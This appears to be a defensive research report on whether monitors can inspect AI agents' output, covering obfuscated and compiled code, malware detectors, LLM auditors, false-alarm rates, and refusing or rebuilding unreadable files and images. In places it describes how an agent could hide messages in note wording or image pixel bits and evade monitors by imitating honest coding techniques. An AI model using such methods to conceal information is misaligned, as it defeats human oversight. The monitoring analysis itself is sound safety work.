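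Obfuscation deliberately makes code hard to analyse. A tool may scramble names, encrypt the text inside the program or tangle the order of its steps. Companies use obfuscation to protect intellectual property and make copying and cheating harder, while malware authors use it to avoid detection.

A packed program contains a compressed or encrypted copy of the original and a short routine that restores it when the program starts. Packing makes downloads smaller and can deter tampering. Someone who inspects the file without running it sees little more than the routine and a block of random-looking data.

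Generated code is the output of another program, often a compiler, which turns the source code people write into instructions for a processor. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) explains that compiling loses the names and structure of the source and rearranges the rest for speed. Programmers rarely mind, because they read the source instead.

An agent that delivers minified or compiled code usually has the source and can hand it over. An outside supplier that obfuscated its code to keep it secret will be less willing to share the source, so a legibility requirement is harder to meet when agents build on other companies' software than when they write everything themselves.

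### Websites, registries, app stores and Windows programs

Most websites run scripts written in JavaScript. *Anything to Hide?* (Skolka, Staicu and Pradel, 2019) trained a classifier to recognise minified and obfuscated scripts and ran it on the 100,000 most popular sites. *Statically Detecting JavaScript Obfuscation and Minification Techniques in the Wild* (Moog, Demmel and colleagues, 2021) did the same for the top 10,000 sites and for 10,000 popular packages on npm, the public registry for sharing JavaScript code. *An Empirical Study of Code Obfuscation Practices in the Google Play Store* (Niroshan, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2025) provides the largest recent count for mobile apps, covering free Android apps.

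Some sites also use WebAssembly, a compact binary format that browsers can run quickly. Web Almanac's *WebAssembly*, part of a regular survey of the web, reports on a crawl from July 2025. The counts for ordinary Windows programs are older. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) uses files that a security company had analysed for its customers and cites a study of web downloads from 2014.

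| Material | Sample | Share that is hard to read |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts on the top 100,000 websites (2019) | 967,149 scripts | 38% minified or obfuscated; under 1% obfuscated |
| Scripts on the top 10,000 websites (2021) | 10,000 sites | 69% of scripts; 89% of sites have at least one |
| Popular npm packages (2021) | 10,000 packages | 9% of scripts; 15% of packages have at least one |
| Free Android apps, 2016 to 2023 | 548,967 apps | 56% obfuscated |
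| Free Android apps from 2023 alone | 65,543 apps | About 66% obfuscated |
| Top Android apps, 2021 to 2023 | 1,000 apps | 92.5% obfuscated |
| WebAssembly on desktop sites (2025) | About 43,000 sites | Source language unidentifiable for 36% of modules |
| Harmless Windows programs, 2015 to 2018 | One security company's customers | Up to 50% packed, depending on the quarter |
| Harmless web downloads (2014) | Part of 3 million downloads | 54% packed |

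The two website figures come from different sites and different classifiers, so the rise from 38 to 69 percent partly reflects the choice of sample. But Moog and colleagues report that websites did minify more over time.

The Android and web studies use the word "obfuscated" differently, so the Android figures aren't directly comparable with the web's 1 percent. Almost every app that Niroshan and colleagues counted as obfuscated had scrambled or shortened names, which a study of websites might call minification. The developers of about 41 percent of these apps used ProGuard, a free tool built into the standard Android programming software. It renames things and optimises the code but can't encrypt text or obscure the order of the program's steps. However, 63 percent of the obfuscated apps encrypted their text, so many developers went well beyond what the default tool offers.

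WebAssembly is still rare, used by 0.35 percent of desktop sites, but its reputation has improved. A study cited in *WebAssembly and Security* (2024) found that half of the sites using it in 2019 did so to mine cryptocurrency or obfuscate code. By 2025, the largest group of modules whose origin Web Almanac could identify came from Microsoft's ordinary programming tools.

### Harmful code is often easy to read

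Harmful code is often not much harder to read than harmless code, so unreadability is a poor warning sign. In three collections of malicious scripts that Moog and colleagues examined, 29 to 73 percent of the scripts were minified or obfuscated, compared with 69 percent on popular websites.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 6,420 malicious package versions from npm for *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* and found that 80.3 percent used no evasion technique. They attribute this to the registry not requiring a scan before publication, which leaves attackers little reason to evade detection. An earlier review, *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), found some kind of obfuscation in 49 percent of malicious packages from several registries.

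Harmless scripts are mostly minified, while malicious ones more often have scrambled names and disguised text. A monitor therefore gains little by treating minified code as suspicious, but has a better chance of catching malicious code if it looks for disguised text. Attackers, or an agent that knew the rule, could respond by using only the techniques that honest programmers use.

### Random-looking bytes

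Some monitors look for packed or encrypted content by measuring the entropy of a file's bytes. Entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all 256 possible values are equally common. Plain English text scores about 4 or 5, and encrypted data scores close to 8. A simple rule might flag every file above 7.5.

Compressed data looks much like encrypted data, so this rule would flag the retailer's compressed dataset, most photographs and videos, and probably the forecasting model. The note to the second agent would pass even if its wording concealed a message.

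The rule also misses many packed files, because many packers lower a file's entropy (*A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification*, 2020). In experiments summarised by Cisco Talos, a security research group, the best of several classifiers recognised only 70 percent of packed samples when the collection included low-entropy packers. High entropy isn't a reliable sign of malice among packed programs either. For one packer, Aghakhani and colleagues found that the section where the program starts had an average entropy of 6.16 in harmless programs and 5.77 in malicious ones.

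Entropy can still help a monitor decide which files to unpack first.

### Classifiers that mistake packing for malice

Security companies also train classifiers on large collections of harmless and malicious programs. A classifier learns whatever separates the two groups, which may be unrelated to what the programs do.

Aghakhani and colleagues showed this by training a classifier on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs. When tested on new harmless programs, it wrongly flagged 2.6 percent of the unpacked ones and 23.4 percent of the 12,647 packed ones. They then trained classifiers on harmless programs packed with one set of packers and malicious programs packed with another, and swapped the packers for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01 and 12.6 percent, far worse than guessing, because the classifiers had learned to recognise the packers.

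In an experiment with nine packers, adding packed harmless programs to the training data cut false alarms on packed programs from 99.8 to 16 percent. But the classifier could still fail on packers missing from its training data, and for one of them it wrongly flagged 83 percent of harmless programs. When the researchers packed everything with strong encryption, the classifier couldn't distinguish harmless programs from malicious ones at all.

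Commercial antivirus products also flagged legitimate programs that had been packed. Aghakhani and colleagues took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with a tool that legitimate companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus products on each file. Of the 613 programs, 564 were each flagged as malicious by more than ten products.

Later work suggests the problem has persisted. Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, found that detectors can learn to associate particular packing routines with harmless or harmful files. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used a small decision tree to imitate a newer classifier and identify the features it relied on. By their count, 85 to 90 percent of the important features were traces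 of packing, details of the file format or fragments of text, all unrelated to malicious behaviour. Their main experiments reused the collection from 2020, so they show that a newer type of classifier has the same problem, but not how well current commercial products perform on current files.

A rule that combines packing with other evidence can still block many harmless programs. Dark Reading's *Unpacking Packed Malware* considers blocking programs that unpack themselves and lack a valid digital signature, which would identify their publisher. This would have stopped 97 percent of the malicious samples, but also 40 percent of the harmless ones.

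### Language models that audit source code

A language model can take into account what a program is for, unlike a count of bytes. This matters because harmless and malicious programs use many of the same functions. For example, an installer and a data-stealing program may both run a command and contact a server.

Guo and colleagues tested 11 detection tools on their malicious packages and on 7,288 popular packages presumed harmless. Two of the tools, SocketAI and IntelGuard, used the same language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published counts and precision figures.

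| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |
| GuardDog | Traces sensitive data to the network and checks install scripts | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision tree version | Learned from 102 malicious examples | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
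| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |

IntelGuard caught more than twice as much as SocketAI with the same model. SocketAI's prompt instructed the model to question its own findings, which led it to withdraw correct ones. SocketAI also skipped every file after the first 20 in a package. A deployer can therefore improve a monitor considerably without buying a stronger model.

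IntelGuard's advantage may be smaller when monitoring AI agents, because it draws on more than 8,000 reports of earlier attacks and a misbehaving agent may do something nobody has reported. The tool did worse on less typical attacks, catching 62.5 percent of packages that inject content into web pages, compared with 98.5 percent of those that send out stolen data.

GPT-4.1 mini is also well behind current models, which would probably score higher. But false alarms are a long-standing problem. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (2026) cites earlier comparisons in which language models often raised false alarms and gave different answers from one run to the next.

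### Reading compiled programs

Grabowski and colleagues tested whether agents could find backdoors in compiled programs without the source code. They took open-source network software, such as a web server, and added hidden ways for an attacker to run commands. The agents could use free tools such as Ghidra, which translates processor instructions back into approximate source code with meaningless names. To succeed, an agent usually had to report the backdoor and give its exact location. The backdoors were simple enough for a skilled person to find fairly easily.

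Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports that the best detection rate rose from 21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March 2025, to 49 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. GPT-5.2 Codex, at its highest setting, found 46 percent of the backdoors and flagged none of the clean programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49 percent but wrongly flagged 17 percent of the clean programs. The average false-alarm rate across models was 28 percent, and Grabowski and colleagues thought a practical tool would need a rate below 0.001 percent. The benchmark has only 33 tasks, so even a perfect record can't show that a model meets that standard.

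In one program, Claude Opus 4.6 found the function with the backdoor and noted that it ran a command, but treated this as a normal feature of the software. It did not trace the command to its source, a message that any attacker could send.

Compiled code is therefore much more legible to AI monitors than it was in early 2025, when models couldn't reliably operate Ghidra. Models released since this test have probably improved further. Legibility also depends on the tools. Ghidra took 40 minutes to load a 50-megabyte web server written in Go and still gave incorrect results, while a commercial tool loaded it in five minutes and produced usable code.

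A careful reading can also be slow. According to Quesma's *sozu-backdoor-detect-negative2*, Claude Opus 4.6 took an average of 43 minutes and $3.98 to clear one clean program. DeepSeek V3.2 cleared it in seven minutes for three cents, but a model that seldom finds anything will clear clean programs cheaply, and this one found only 12 percent of the backdoors in the main test.

### Ten harmful artifacts in a million

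These error rates look very different when harmful artifacts are rare. Suppose a large company's agents produce a million artifacts a day, of which ten are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others will find

0.90 × 10 = 9 harmful artifacts

and raise

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 false alarms.

Only about one alarm in 1,100 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor's false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009 percent, which is close to the limit Grabowski and colleagues wanted.

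In the npm test, where nearly half of the packages were malicious, 98 percent of IntelGuard's alarms were correct. If only ten of a million artifacts were harmful, the same error rates would produce about 9 real alarms and 14,800 false ones. A deployer who reads only the precision figure in a published test could therefore expect far too few false alarms.

A lower false-alarm rate can make a monitor practical. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector set to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Over 37 days it examined 91,949 packages, about 2,500 a day, and averaged 2.48 malicious packages found and two false alarms a day. The detector was practical partly because malicious packages made up at least 0.1 percent of the total, a hundred times the share assumed above.

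Nobody knows what share of AI agents' artifacts is harmful, and that share may change. If a training mistake teaches an agent to cheat, a large part of its work may suddenly become harmful. If 10,000 of a million artifacts were harmful, the same monitor would catch 9,000 of them and raise 9,900 false alarms, so nearly half of its alarms would be real. A sudden rise in alarms about one agent may therefore be more informative than any single alarm.

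A second monitor can also help by checking the first one's alarms. If it has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it would cut the false alarms from 10,000 to 100 and keep about eight of the nine real ones. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller in practice, and there would be none if the second monitor repeated all of the first one's errors.

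### Refusing everything unreadable

A monitor could instead refuse whatever it can't read. If the million daily artifacts resembled popular npm packages, about 15 percent would contain minified or obfuscated code, so the monitor would refuse about 150,000 of them. It would stop at most two of the ten harmful ones, because about 80 percent of malicious packages use no evasion.

As a rough guide to the labour involved, Guo and colleagues needed about 287 hours of expert time to check 7,787 suspected packages, or 2.2 minutes each. The checks were this fast because automated tools had already pointed the experts to the sensitive parts of the code.

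| Rule | Harmful artifacts stopped, out of 10 | Harmless artifacts stopped | Hours to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag what looks harmful | 9 | 10,000 | 370 |
| Refuse what is unreadable, if the mix resembles npm packages | At most 2 | 150,000 | 5,500 |
| Refuse what is unreadable, if the mix resembles website scripts | 3 to 7 | 690,000 | 25,000 |

Reviewing the alarms in the first row would take 46 people working eight hours a day, or about 41 hours of work for each harmful artifact found. The second row would take about 690 people and the third more than 3,000. These figures combine studies from different years and assume that unreadable code takes no longer to review than other code, so the actual totals for refusal could be considerably higher.

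Refusing unreadable artifacts is therefore a very poor way to detect harm. The better argument for the policy is that it forces agents to submit work that other checks can handle. Three of the tools that Guo and colleagues tested caught 59 to 66 percent of malicious packages overall, but no more than 27 percent of those with disguised text. If agents had to deliver plain source code, such tools would miss less malicious code.

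Most refusals also don't need to reach a person, because the monitor can ask the agent for the source and rebuild the file from it. If agents could supply the source for 95 percent of the refused artifacts, people would have to review the remaining 7,500. The company would still need to test the final version, because Skolka and colleagues found that only about half of the code transformed by existing minification and obfuscation tools behaved exactly as before.

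The retailer's fifty agents make only 500 deliveries a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces five false alarms a day, which take about 11 minutes to review. If harmful deliveries are as rare as in the example, one will arrive about every 200 days, after roughly a thousand false alarms, and by then the reviewer may be approving everything by reflex. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that analysts had more than 4,000 false alarms to inspect each week on PyPI, and that such false alarms lead organisations to loosen their detection tools or turn them off.

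## Systems that already refuse, rewrite or rebuild what they cannot read

A company that refused every unreadable file from its agents would mostly refuse harmless ones. Several institutions have nevertheless enforced similar rules for years on browser extensions, radio messages, government documents and free software. They made the rules workable largely by deciding which unreadable material to allow.

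### Chrome's ban on obfuscated code

In October 2018 Google banned obfuscated code from extensions in the Chrome Web Store. Extensions are small programs that add features to the Chrome browser, and the store then had more than 180,000 of them. According to the announcement, Chromium Blog's *Trustworthy Chrome Extensions, by default* (2018), the ban also covered any code that an extension fetched from the web. It applied to new extensions immediately, while existing ones had 90 days to comply or be removed.

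Google's main reason was that obfuscation made extensions much harder to review. Over 70 percent of the malicious and rule-breaking extensions it blocked contained obfuscated code. Google also argued that honest developers gained little from obfuscation, because an extension runs on the user's own computer, where a determined person can still work out what it does, and because obfuscated code runs more slowly and uses more memory.

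We can't tell from the 70 percent figure how many harmless extensions the ban affected. Suppose 1,000 of the 180,000 extensions were harmful and 700 of those were obfuscated. If 5 percent of the harmless extensions were also obfuscated, the ban would have affected 8,950 of them, or about 13 for each harmful extension it affected.

Google kept the number down by continuing to allow minification, which most scripts on popular websites have undergone. Google's *Code Readability Requirements* allows developers to remove spacing and comments, shorten names and combine files. Google considers minified code much easier to review than obfuscated code. In the thread *Question about Chrome Extension file naming and source maps* (Jagadeesh Ch, 2025), a developer asked about using random file names and leaving out source maps, the files that link minified code to the original. Oliver Dunk of Google replied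 that both were fine and that the review team was prepared to handle them.

The rule has a commercial cost. Ilia P (2023), in *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, was willing to let Google read an extension's code but did not want competitors to copy it, and asked why Google couldn't obfuscate the code after reviewing it. That would protect the developer but make the extension harder for independent researchers to inspect.

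Harmful extensions still got into the store after the ban. Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass counted about 280 million installations of extensions containing malware between July 2020 and February 2023, and found that such extensions stayed in the store for about 380 days on average. In 2024 Google put the share of installations that contained malware below 1 percent. Neither figure isolates the effect of the ban, because there was no comparable store without one. An extension with readable code can also steal data if the reviewer doesn't recognise what the code does.

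### Mozilla rebuilds the extension

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also bans obfuscation and allows minification in extensions, but its *Source code submission* rules require developers who use a tool that makes code hard to read to upload the original source with every version, along with build instructions. A reviewer follows the instructions, and the result must match the submitted extension exactly. Without this comparison, a developer could show the reviewer harmless source code and put a backdoor in the minified version.

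To make the comparison possible, Mozilla requires developers to use open source build tools that run on the reviewer's own computer. Developers must also specify the exact versions of those tools and of any other software their code depends on. If they don't describe their build environment, reviewers use a standard one, which Mozilla specifies down to the operating system version and the amount of memory. Mozilla's *Add-on Policies* also prohibit unmaintained build tools and allow reviewers to ask for changes to source code that is still too hard to review.

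Only a small group of reviewers sees the source, and Mozilla does not redistribute it. This partly answers Ilia P's complaint, since competitors get only the minified version. A skilled programmer can still learn a lot from that version, however.

Mozilla has made an exception for standard libraries, collections of code that many programs share. In an older post, Mozilla advised developers not to attach source code if the only unreadable parts of an extension were minified third-party libraries. Its current policies forbid modified copies of such libraries, so a reviewer can compare the file with the published release instead of reading it. An agent's deployer could check any file that has a trusted original in the same way.

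Mozilla's approach can also produce false positives. In *my FOSS addon has been rejected*, the developer of an extension for classical music complained that Mozilla had removed it for obfuscation after more than two months in the store. The developer had only combined and minified the code, and the source was publicly available on GitHub. This is only the developer's account, so it is unclear whether the reviewer made a mistake or the developer had not submitted the source in the required way.

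Google believes that minification typically speeds up extensions, while Mozilla sees no significant benefit because the browser loads an extension's code from the user's own disk. If Mozilla is right, a deployer could ban minified code in similar programs with little loss of speed.

Both companies define obfuscation partly by its purpose. For Mozilla, it is a change "intended to make it difficult" for people to understand the code, whereas minification is meant to make files smaller. This distinction spares many honest developers, but a reviewer has to infer the purpose from the file, and an AI agent's purpose is even harder to infer. Mozilla also requires source code that rebuilds to exactly the same file, which a reviewer can test without knowing what the developer intended.

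### Amateur radio's ban on secret messages

Amateur radio operators share their frequencies with strangers around the world and generally may not use them for business. US regulations (eCFR) prohibit "messages encoded for the purpose of obscuring their meaning". The Federal Communications Commission's *In the Matter of Don Rolph* (2013) explains that the agency relies heavily on amateurs to police each other. Operators have to understand a message to know whether it breaks the rules. This monitoring costs little because the listeners are volunteers who are on the air anyway.

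If listening isn't enough, the FCC can order a station to stop using a digital code that the rules don't list. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the FCC could also require the station to keep a record of its digital messages that could be converted back to the original information.

The rules make several exceptions. Operators may send commands to an amateur satellite in a secret code, presumably so that strangers can't take control of it, and satellites may send back specially coded measurements. The rules also don't count control signals for model aircraft, or measurements sent from stations on or near the ground, as codes meant to obscure. These signals have narrow, known purposes. A deployer might similarly let agents use encryption keys or machine formats for specified tasks while requiring ordinary language elsewhere.

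In 2013 Don Rolph asked the FCC for another exception to its ban on encryption in amateur radio, this time for sensitive information in emergencies. He argued that agencies needed encryption for some of their data, such as medical information, and that the ban made amateurs less useful to them. More than 300 people and organisations commented, and twice as many opposed the change as supported it. The FCC dismissed the petition. It found no evidence that the ban was impairing emergency work, and noted that almost no public safety agencies had supported the change. ARRL, the national association for amateur radio, knew of no agency that was reluctant to use amateurs because of the ban. However, one commenter reported that talks about providing back-up communications for a city's hospital had broken down over encryption.

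The ban therefore appears to have done little harm, partly because agencies had other channels. The FCC had pointed out in an earlier case that disaster relief organisations could use their own frequencies for unsuitable messages. A retailer that forbids encrypted messages between its AI agents also needs a separate, approved route for customer records.

### When a documented code is still hard to read

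International radio rules once required amateurs in different countries to use "plain language" with each other (Federal Register, 2006). That was clear enough for speech and Morse code, but it became ambiguous when amateurs began sending digital signals, all of which are encoded. In 2003 the world's governments replaced the requirement with a ban on encoding messages to obscure their meaning, and the FCC adopted matching wording in 2006.

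This left a dispute over messages that nobody means to hide but that are unreadable in practice. In 2019 New York University, concerned about compressed email sent by radio, asked the FCC to declare that the ban also covers messages that listeners cannot readily decode over the air. An amateur radio operator named Kolarik separately petitioned the FCC to require that anyone be able to freely decode every digital format, according to ARRL's *Petition for Rule Making Calls for Amateur Digital Mode Transparency*. Kolarik argued that listeners otherwise could not detect commercial or other prohibited content.

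ARRL (2019) opposed NYU's request. It argued that "readily decoded" was hopelessly vague, since many listeners can't understand a foreign language and even ordinary speech can be unintelligible when reception is poor. In ARRL's view, a message isn't encrypted if the means of understanding it are generally available. The rules already allow amateurs to use any technique whose technical characteristics are public. Compression also shortens transmissions, which saves scarce radio frequencies and helps messages get through in bad conditions.

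ARRL pointed to amateurs who had monitored the disputed signals from hundreds of miles away, some of them with a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap computer. But it acknowledged that this work was fairly new and still in progress, although the documentation had been public for years and in some cases decades. During that time, most people who heard the messages could not read them, though in principle anyone willing to build the software could have. According to ARRL's *FCC Asked to Clarify Amateur Rules Governing Encrypted or Encoded Messages*, NYU also questioned in its petition how well the new software would work when parts of a signal were lost, as often happens over long distances.

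In *Amendment of Part 97 of the Commission's Amateur Radio Service Rules* (2023), the FCC relaxed its limits on digital signals but took no action on NYU's request. The lesson for a deployer is that the monitor needs a working decoder, not just a published format, before the agents start using that format. The decoder also has to handle the messages as the monitor receives them.

### Taking documents apart and rebuilding them

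Organisations that receive documents from outsiders often rewrite them instead of judging whether they are safe. The technique is called content disarm and reconstruction, and it is a practical version of the active warden. Nexor's *Content Disarm and Reconstruction*, from a company that sells such systems, describes the usual steps:

1. The software checks what type of file it has received and whether its structure is sound.
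2. It breaks the file into components, such as text, images, scripts and embedded objects.
3. It discards all active or high-risk components, whether or not they look harmful.
4. It builds a new file from what is left.

Unlike a virus scanner, the software doesn't need to recognise an attack, because in the third step it keeps only the kinds of content on its permitted list. MITRE's *Content Rebuild* adds that rebuilding a file to its specification also removes any parts that the rest of the file never refers to.

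In *Content Filtering* (2025), part of the security manual for government agencies, New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) advises agencies to convert files to a different format, where possible, when they cross from one security zone to another. GCSB considers this safer than cleaning a file and keeping its format. The manual gives four examples of conversion, and the recipient loses something in each.

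| Conversion | What the recipient may lose |
|---|---|
| Word document to PDF | Macros and easy editing |
| PowerPoint presentation to a series of images | Searchable text, animations and speaker notes |
| Excel spreadsheet to a plain table of values | Formulas, charts, formatting and additional sheets |
| PDF to plain text | Images, layout and often the structure of tables |

Macros, small programs inside a document, are usually the most noticeable loss. If the retailer's accountant uses a macro to calculate tax in a spreadsheet, the cleaned version will open normally but won't calculate the tax. Unusual layouts may also be damaged, because the software can rebuild only the features its makers designed it to handle.

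Rebuilding a file also breaks its digital signature, since changing even one byte of the signed content invalidates it. GCSB advises agencies to verify a signature when a file arrives. The filter could then sign the new file, but the recipient would have to trust the filter instead of checking the original sender's signature. For a contract, the organisation may also need to keep the original somewhere safe.

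GCSB recommends that filters decrypt everything, unpack archives within set limits on computing resources, and block whatever they still can't inspect. Agencies should have an exception process for blocked files that somebody legitimately needs. If a filter flags data as suspicious, someone other than the sender must approve it before it can pass. Systems classified as Confidential or above must block all incoming programs and active content, so an agent's code change could not enter by this route.

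### Details that survive the cleaning

Rewriting a document works only if it covers everything in it. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao, 2021) examined 39,664 PDF files published by 75 security agencies in 47 countries. Only seven of the agencies had cleaned any of their files, and 65 percent of the cleaned files still contained sensitive information. Some agencies had removed data at the surface but left it deeper in the file. These agencies had an unusually strong interest in secrecy, so a retailer should not assume that a button marked "remove hidden data" removes all of it.

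A page converted to a picture can still carry hidden information. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) examines redacted PDFs, in which part of the text is blacked out. The exact positions of the remaining letters can provide clues to the missing words, because PDFs may shift each letter by less than the width of a pixel. Turning the page into an image makes the redaction more secure but does not remove all the clues, because the image has to keep the text in roughly the same place to look right.

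The retailer could remove those clues by extracting the permitted words and setting them in a new layout. This would work for a sales report, but not for a court document that lawyers need to cite by page and line.

### Saving an image again

An image file can contain extra material around the picture, in comments, labels or data at the end of the file, or in the colours of the picture itself. Saving the image again affects these two kinds of material very differently.

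*On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) tests a defence against the first kind. A polyglot is a file that is valid in two formats, so one program may open it as a photograph while another runs it as a script. The researchers first wrote rules to detect images with extra content, but these found only 82 percent of them. They then built ImSan, a tool that loads the picture and writes a new file containing only what is needed to display it. They tried it on 392 image polyglots, inspected the results by hand, and found that it had removed the extra content from all of them.

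That is a strong result for rewriting over detection, although the sample was small and nobody had designed the files to defeat ImSan. ImSan also has to run in isolation, since a malicious image might exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. The researchers recommend rebuilding every format that tools can handle reliably and using a trained detector for the rest, because writing a rebuilding program for every complicated format would be too much work. They did not evaluate commercial rebuilding tools.

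ImSan is much less effective against information in the picture itself. If it saves a picture in a format that preserves every pixel exactly, any information in the colours survives. The monitor has to change the colours to remove it, which reduces visual quality somewhat.

The tradeoff is easy to calculate for a simple case. Each pixel of an ordinary colour image has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a number from 0 to 255, which takes eight binary digits. The lowest digits make the smallest difference to the colour. A monitor can set them to the same fixed pattern throughout the image, which gives those digits a canonical form. A standard measure of the damage is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels:

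PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared change in the values, and a higher PSNR means less damage. For an image of one million pixels whose lowest digits were evenly mixed, the results would be as follows.

| Lowest digits fixed in each value | Hidden data they could have held | Largest change to a value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 375 kilobytes | 1 | 51.1 dB |
| 2 | 750 kilobytes | 2 | 46.4 dB |
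| 3 | 1,125 kilobytes | 4 | 40.7 dB |
| 4 | 1,500 kilobytes | 8 | 34.8 dB |

Changes are usually hard to see above about 40 decibels, so the monitor could remove more than a megabyte of possible hidden data from a photograph with little visible loss. If it fixed four digits, a clear sky might show bands of colour. An X-ray would need more care, because the detail it must keep may include differences too faint for most people to notice.

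These figures cover only data in the lowest digits. A sender could hide data in larger features of the image, which the monitor can't change without altering what people see. Companies design invisible watermarks to survive compression and resizing, so some information can get through. They generally hold far less than a megabyte, but an encryption key needs only 16 bytes.

The monitor can avoid the problem for the retailer's chart by redrawing it from the forecasting errors, with its own colours, fonts and scale. The only information left from the agent is then in the numbers and the choice of what to plot. The monitor can't do this for a photograph, because there is no underlying data to redraw it from.

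### What Debian counts as source

Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, has required source code for the programs in its main collection since 1997. Its guidelines don't define source, but its reviewers commonly rely on the GNU General Public License, a widely used software licence that defines source as the form of a work people prefer for modifying it.

This definition of source excludes a minified script, even though it is text, because programmers would rather edit the original. The source of a diagram may be a layered drawing instead of the exported image. A file that a person wrote directly may be its own source. The definition works for many kinds of artifact because it depends on how people make changes, whereas a list of approved formats would soon be out of date.

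Debian volunteers review new packages before admitting them and can reject those with missing source. The people who prepare packages sometimes have to remove a minified file and build a replacement, or leave out a feature. Debian keeps software that doesn't meet its guidelines in separate collections. Although the project was founded on free software, its developers voted in 2022 to include closed firmware in the official installer, because many computers would not work properly without it. Firmware is the software that runs inside devices such as Wi-Fi cards, and closed firmware comes in files that people can't read.

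Debian's definition of source has a weakness when the author is an AI agent. An agent might readily modify compressed code without comments, and that code would then count as source. A deployer should therefore define source as the form a human programmer, or a named monitor, would choose to edit.

### Building twice and comparing

Mozilla's reviewers confirm, one extension at a time, that the program matches its source. The Reproducible Builds project, which grew out of work at Debian that began in 2013, aims to let anyone do the same for whole operating systems. A build is reproducible if the same source, build environment and instructions always produce the same file, bit for bit.

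Ordinary builds often fail this test for trivial reasons. Many programs record the date and time they were built. Others include the name of the build folder or list their files in whatever order the disk returned them. Language settings, time zones, random numbers and the order in which parallel processors finish their work can also affect the result. Developers fix these problems by supplying a standard date, sorting the lists and recording the exact version of every tool.

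Most packages can meet this standard. In 2021 Chris Lamb and Stefano Zacchiroli reported that about 95 percent of the packages in Debian's development version were reproducible. The project tested this by building each package twice under different conditions, which is somewhat easier than reproducing the exact file that users download. In 2025 Julien Malka, Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann tried to rebuild more than 700,000 packages from past versions of Nixpkgs, another large software collection. Over 99 percent built successfully, and between 69 and 91 percent matched the originals bit for bit, depending on the version. The share that matched tended to rise over time. Embedded dates accounted for about 15 percent of the mismatches.

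The remaining packages are a problem for a strict rule. If 5 percent of the retailer's 500 daily deliveries failed to match for innocent reasons, its monitor would raise 25 false alarms a day. The retailer could avoid most of them by giving every agent the same build environment, or by installing the monitor's own build instead of the agent's.

If the source and environment allow only one possible output, a compiled file that matches the rebuilt one can't carry any message that isn't already in the source or environment. The agent can still hide information in the source, but the monitor no longer has to examine the compiled file separately.

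A match also provides no evidence that the program is harmless. It shows where the file came from, but malicious source produces the same malicious program every time. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was in the released source package, so independent builders who started from that package could have reproduced it. Somebody still has to read the source or test what the program does.

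Independent builders may also share a compromised tool. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly inserts a backdoor into the programs it builds, including new versions of itself. Builders who all used that compiler would get matching results, so comparing them would not reveal the backdoor. If three builders each had an independent 1 percent chance of being compromised in the same way, all three would be compromised only one time in a million, but sharing a compiler means the chances are no longer independent. Building with unrelated compilers provides better evidence but takes more work.

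### Rebuilding datasets and trained models

Many datasets are as easy to reproduce as programs. The retailer's agent can supply the script that extracted the sales from the ledger, and the monitor can run it on a frozen copy of the ledger, sort the rows and compare the result with the agent's dataset. This check takes little effort and would reveal forty altered prices in a million rows, but not a mistake that was already in the ledger.

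The method fails when part of the dataset has no stable source. Web pages change, and a person who labels the same photographs twice may give different answers. The monitor then has to keep a copy of the original pages or labels and treat them as source, but it can still rebuild everything the agent made from them.

Trained models are harder to rebuild exactly, partly because computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of addition can change the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between runs or between types of processor. These differences can grow during training until the original and rebuilt models have noticeably different weights, even if both forecast sales equally well.

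In 2024 Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh exactly reproduced the training of a 23-million-parameter image model and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 across three types of graphics processor. They trained with greater numerical precision than they needed, rounded the intermediate results, and recorded how to round the ambiguous cases. The result shows that rounding differences between processors can be overcome, but not that a frontier developer could do this cheaply, because the largest current models are thousands of times bigger and train on many processors at once.

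Repeating the whole training run also doubles the computing. A monitor could reduce this by having the developer save the model at regular intervals and repeating only some of the segments between saves. But if someone had tampered with a single segment, repeating a random tenth of them would find it only one time in ten.

There is no agreement yet on what counts as a model's source. Debian's usual reasoning suggests it might include all the training data, since someone who wanted to change the model thoroughly would need it. In 2025 Debian's developers considered a proposal to settle the question, but its author withdrew it before a vote. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, took a more lenient position in 2024. It asks for the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent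 system. That is useful for researchers, but an equivalent system won't match the original bit for bit, so it can't prove where a particular set of weights came from.

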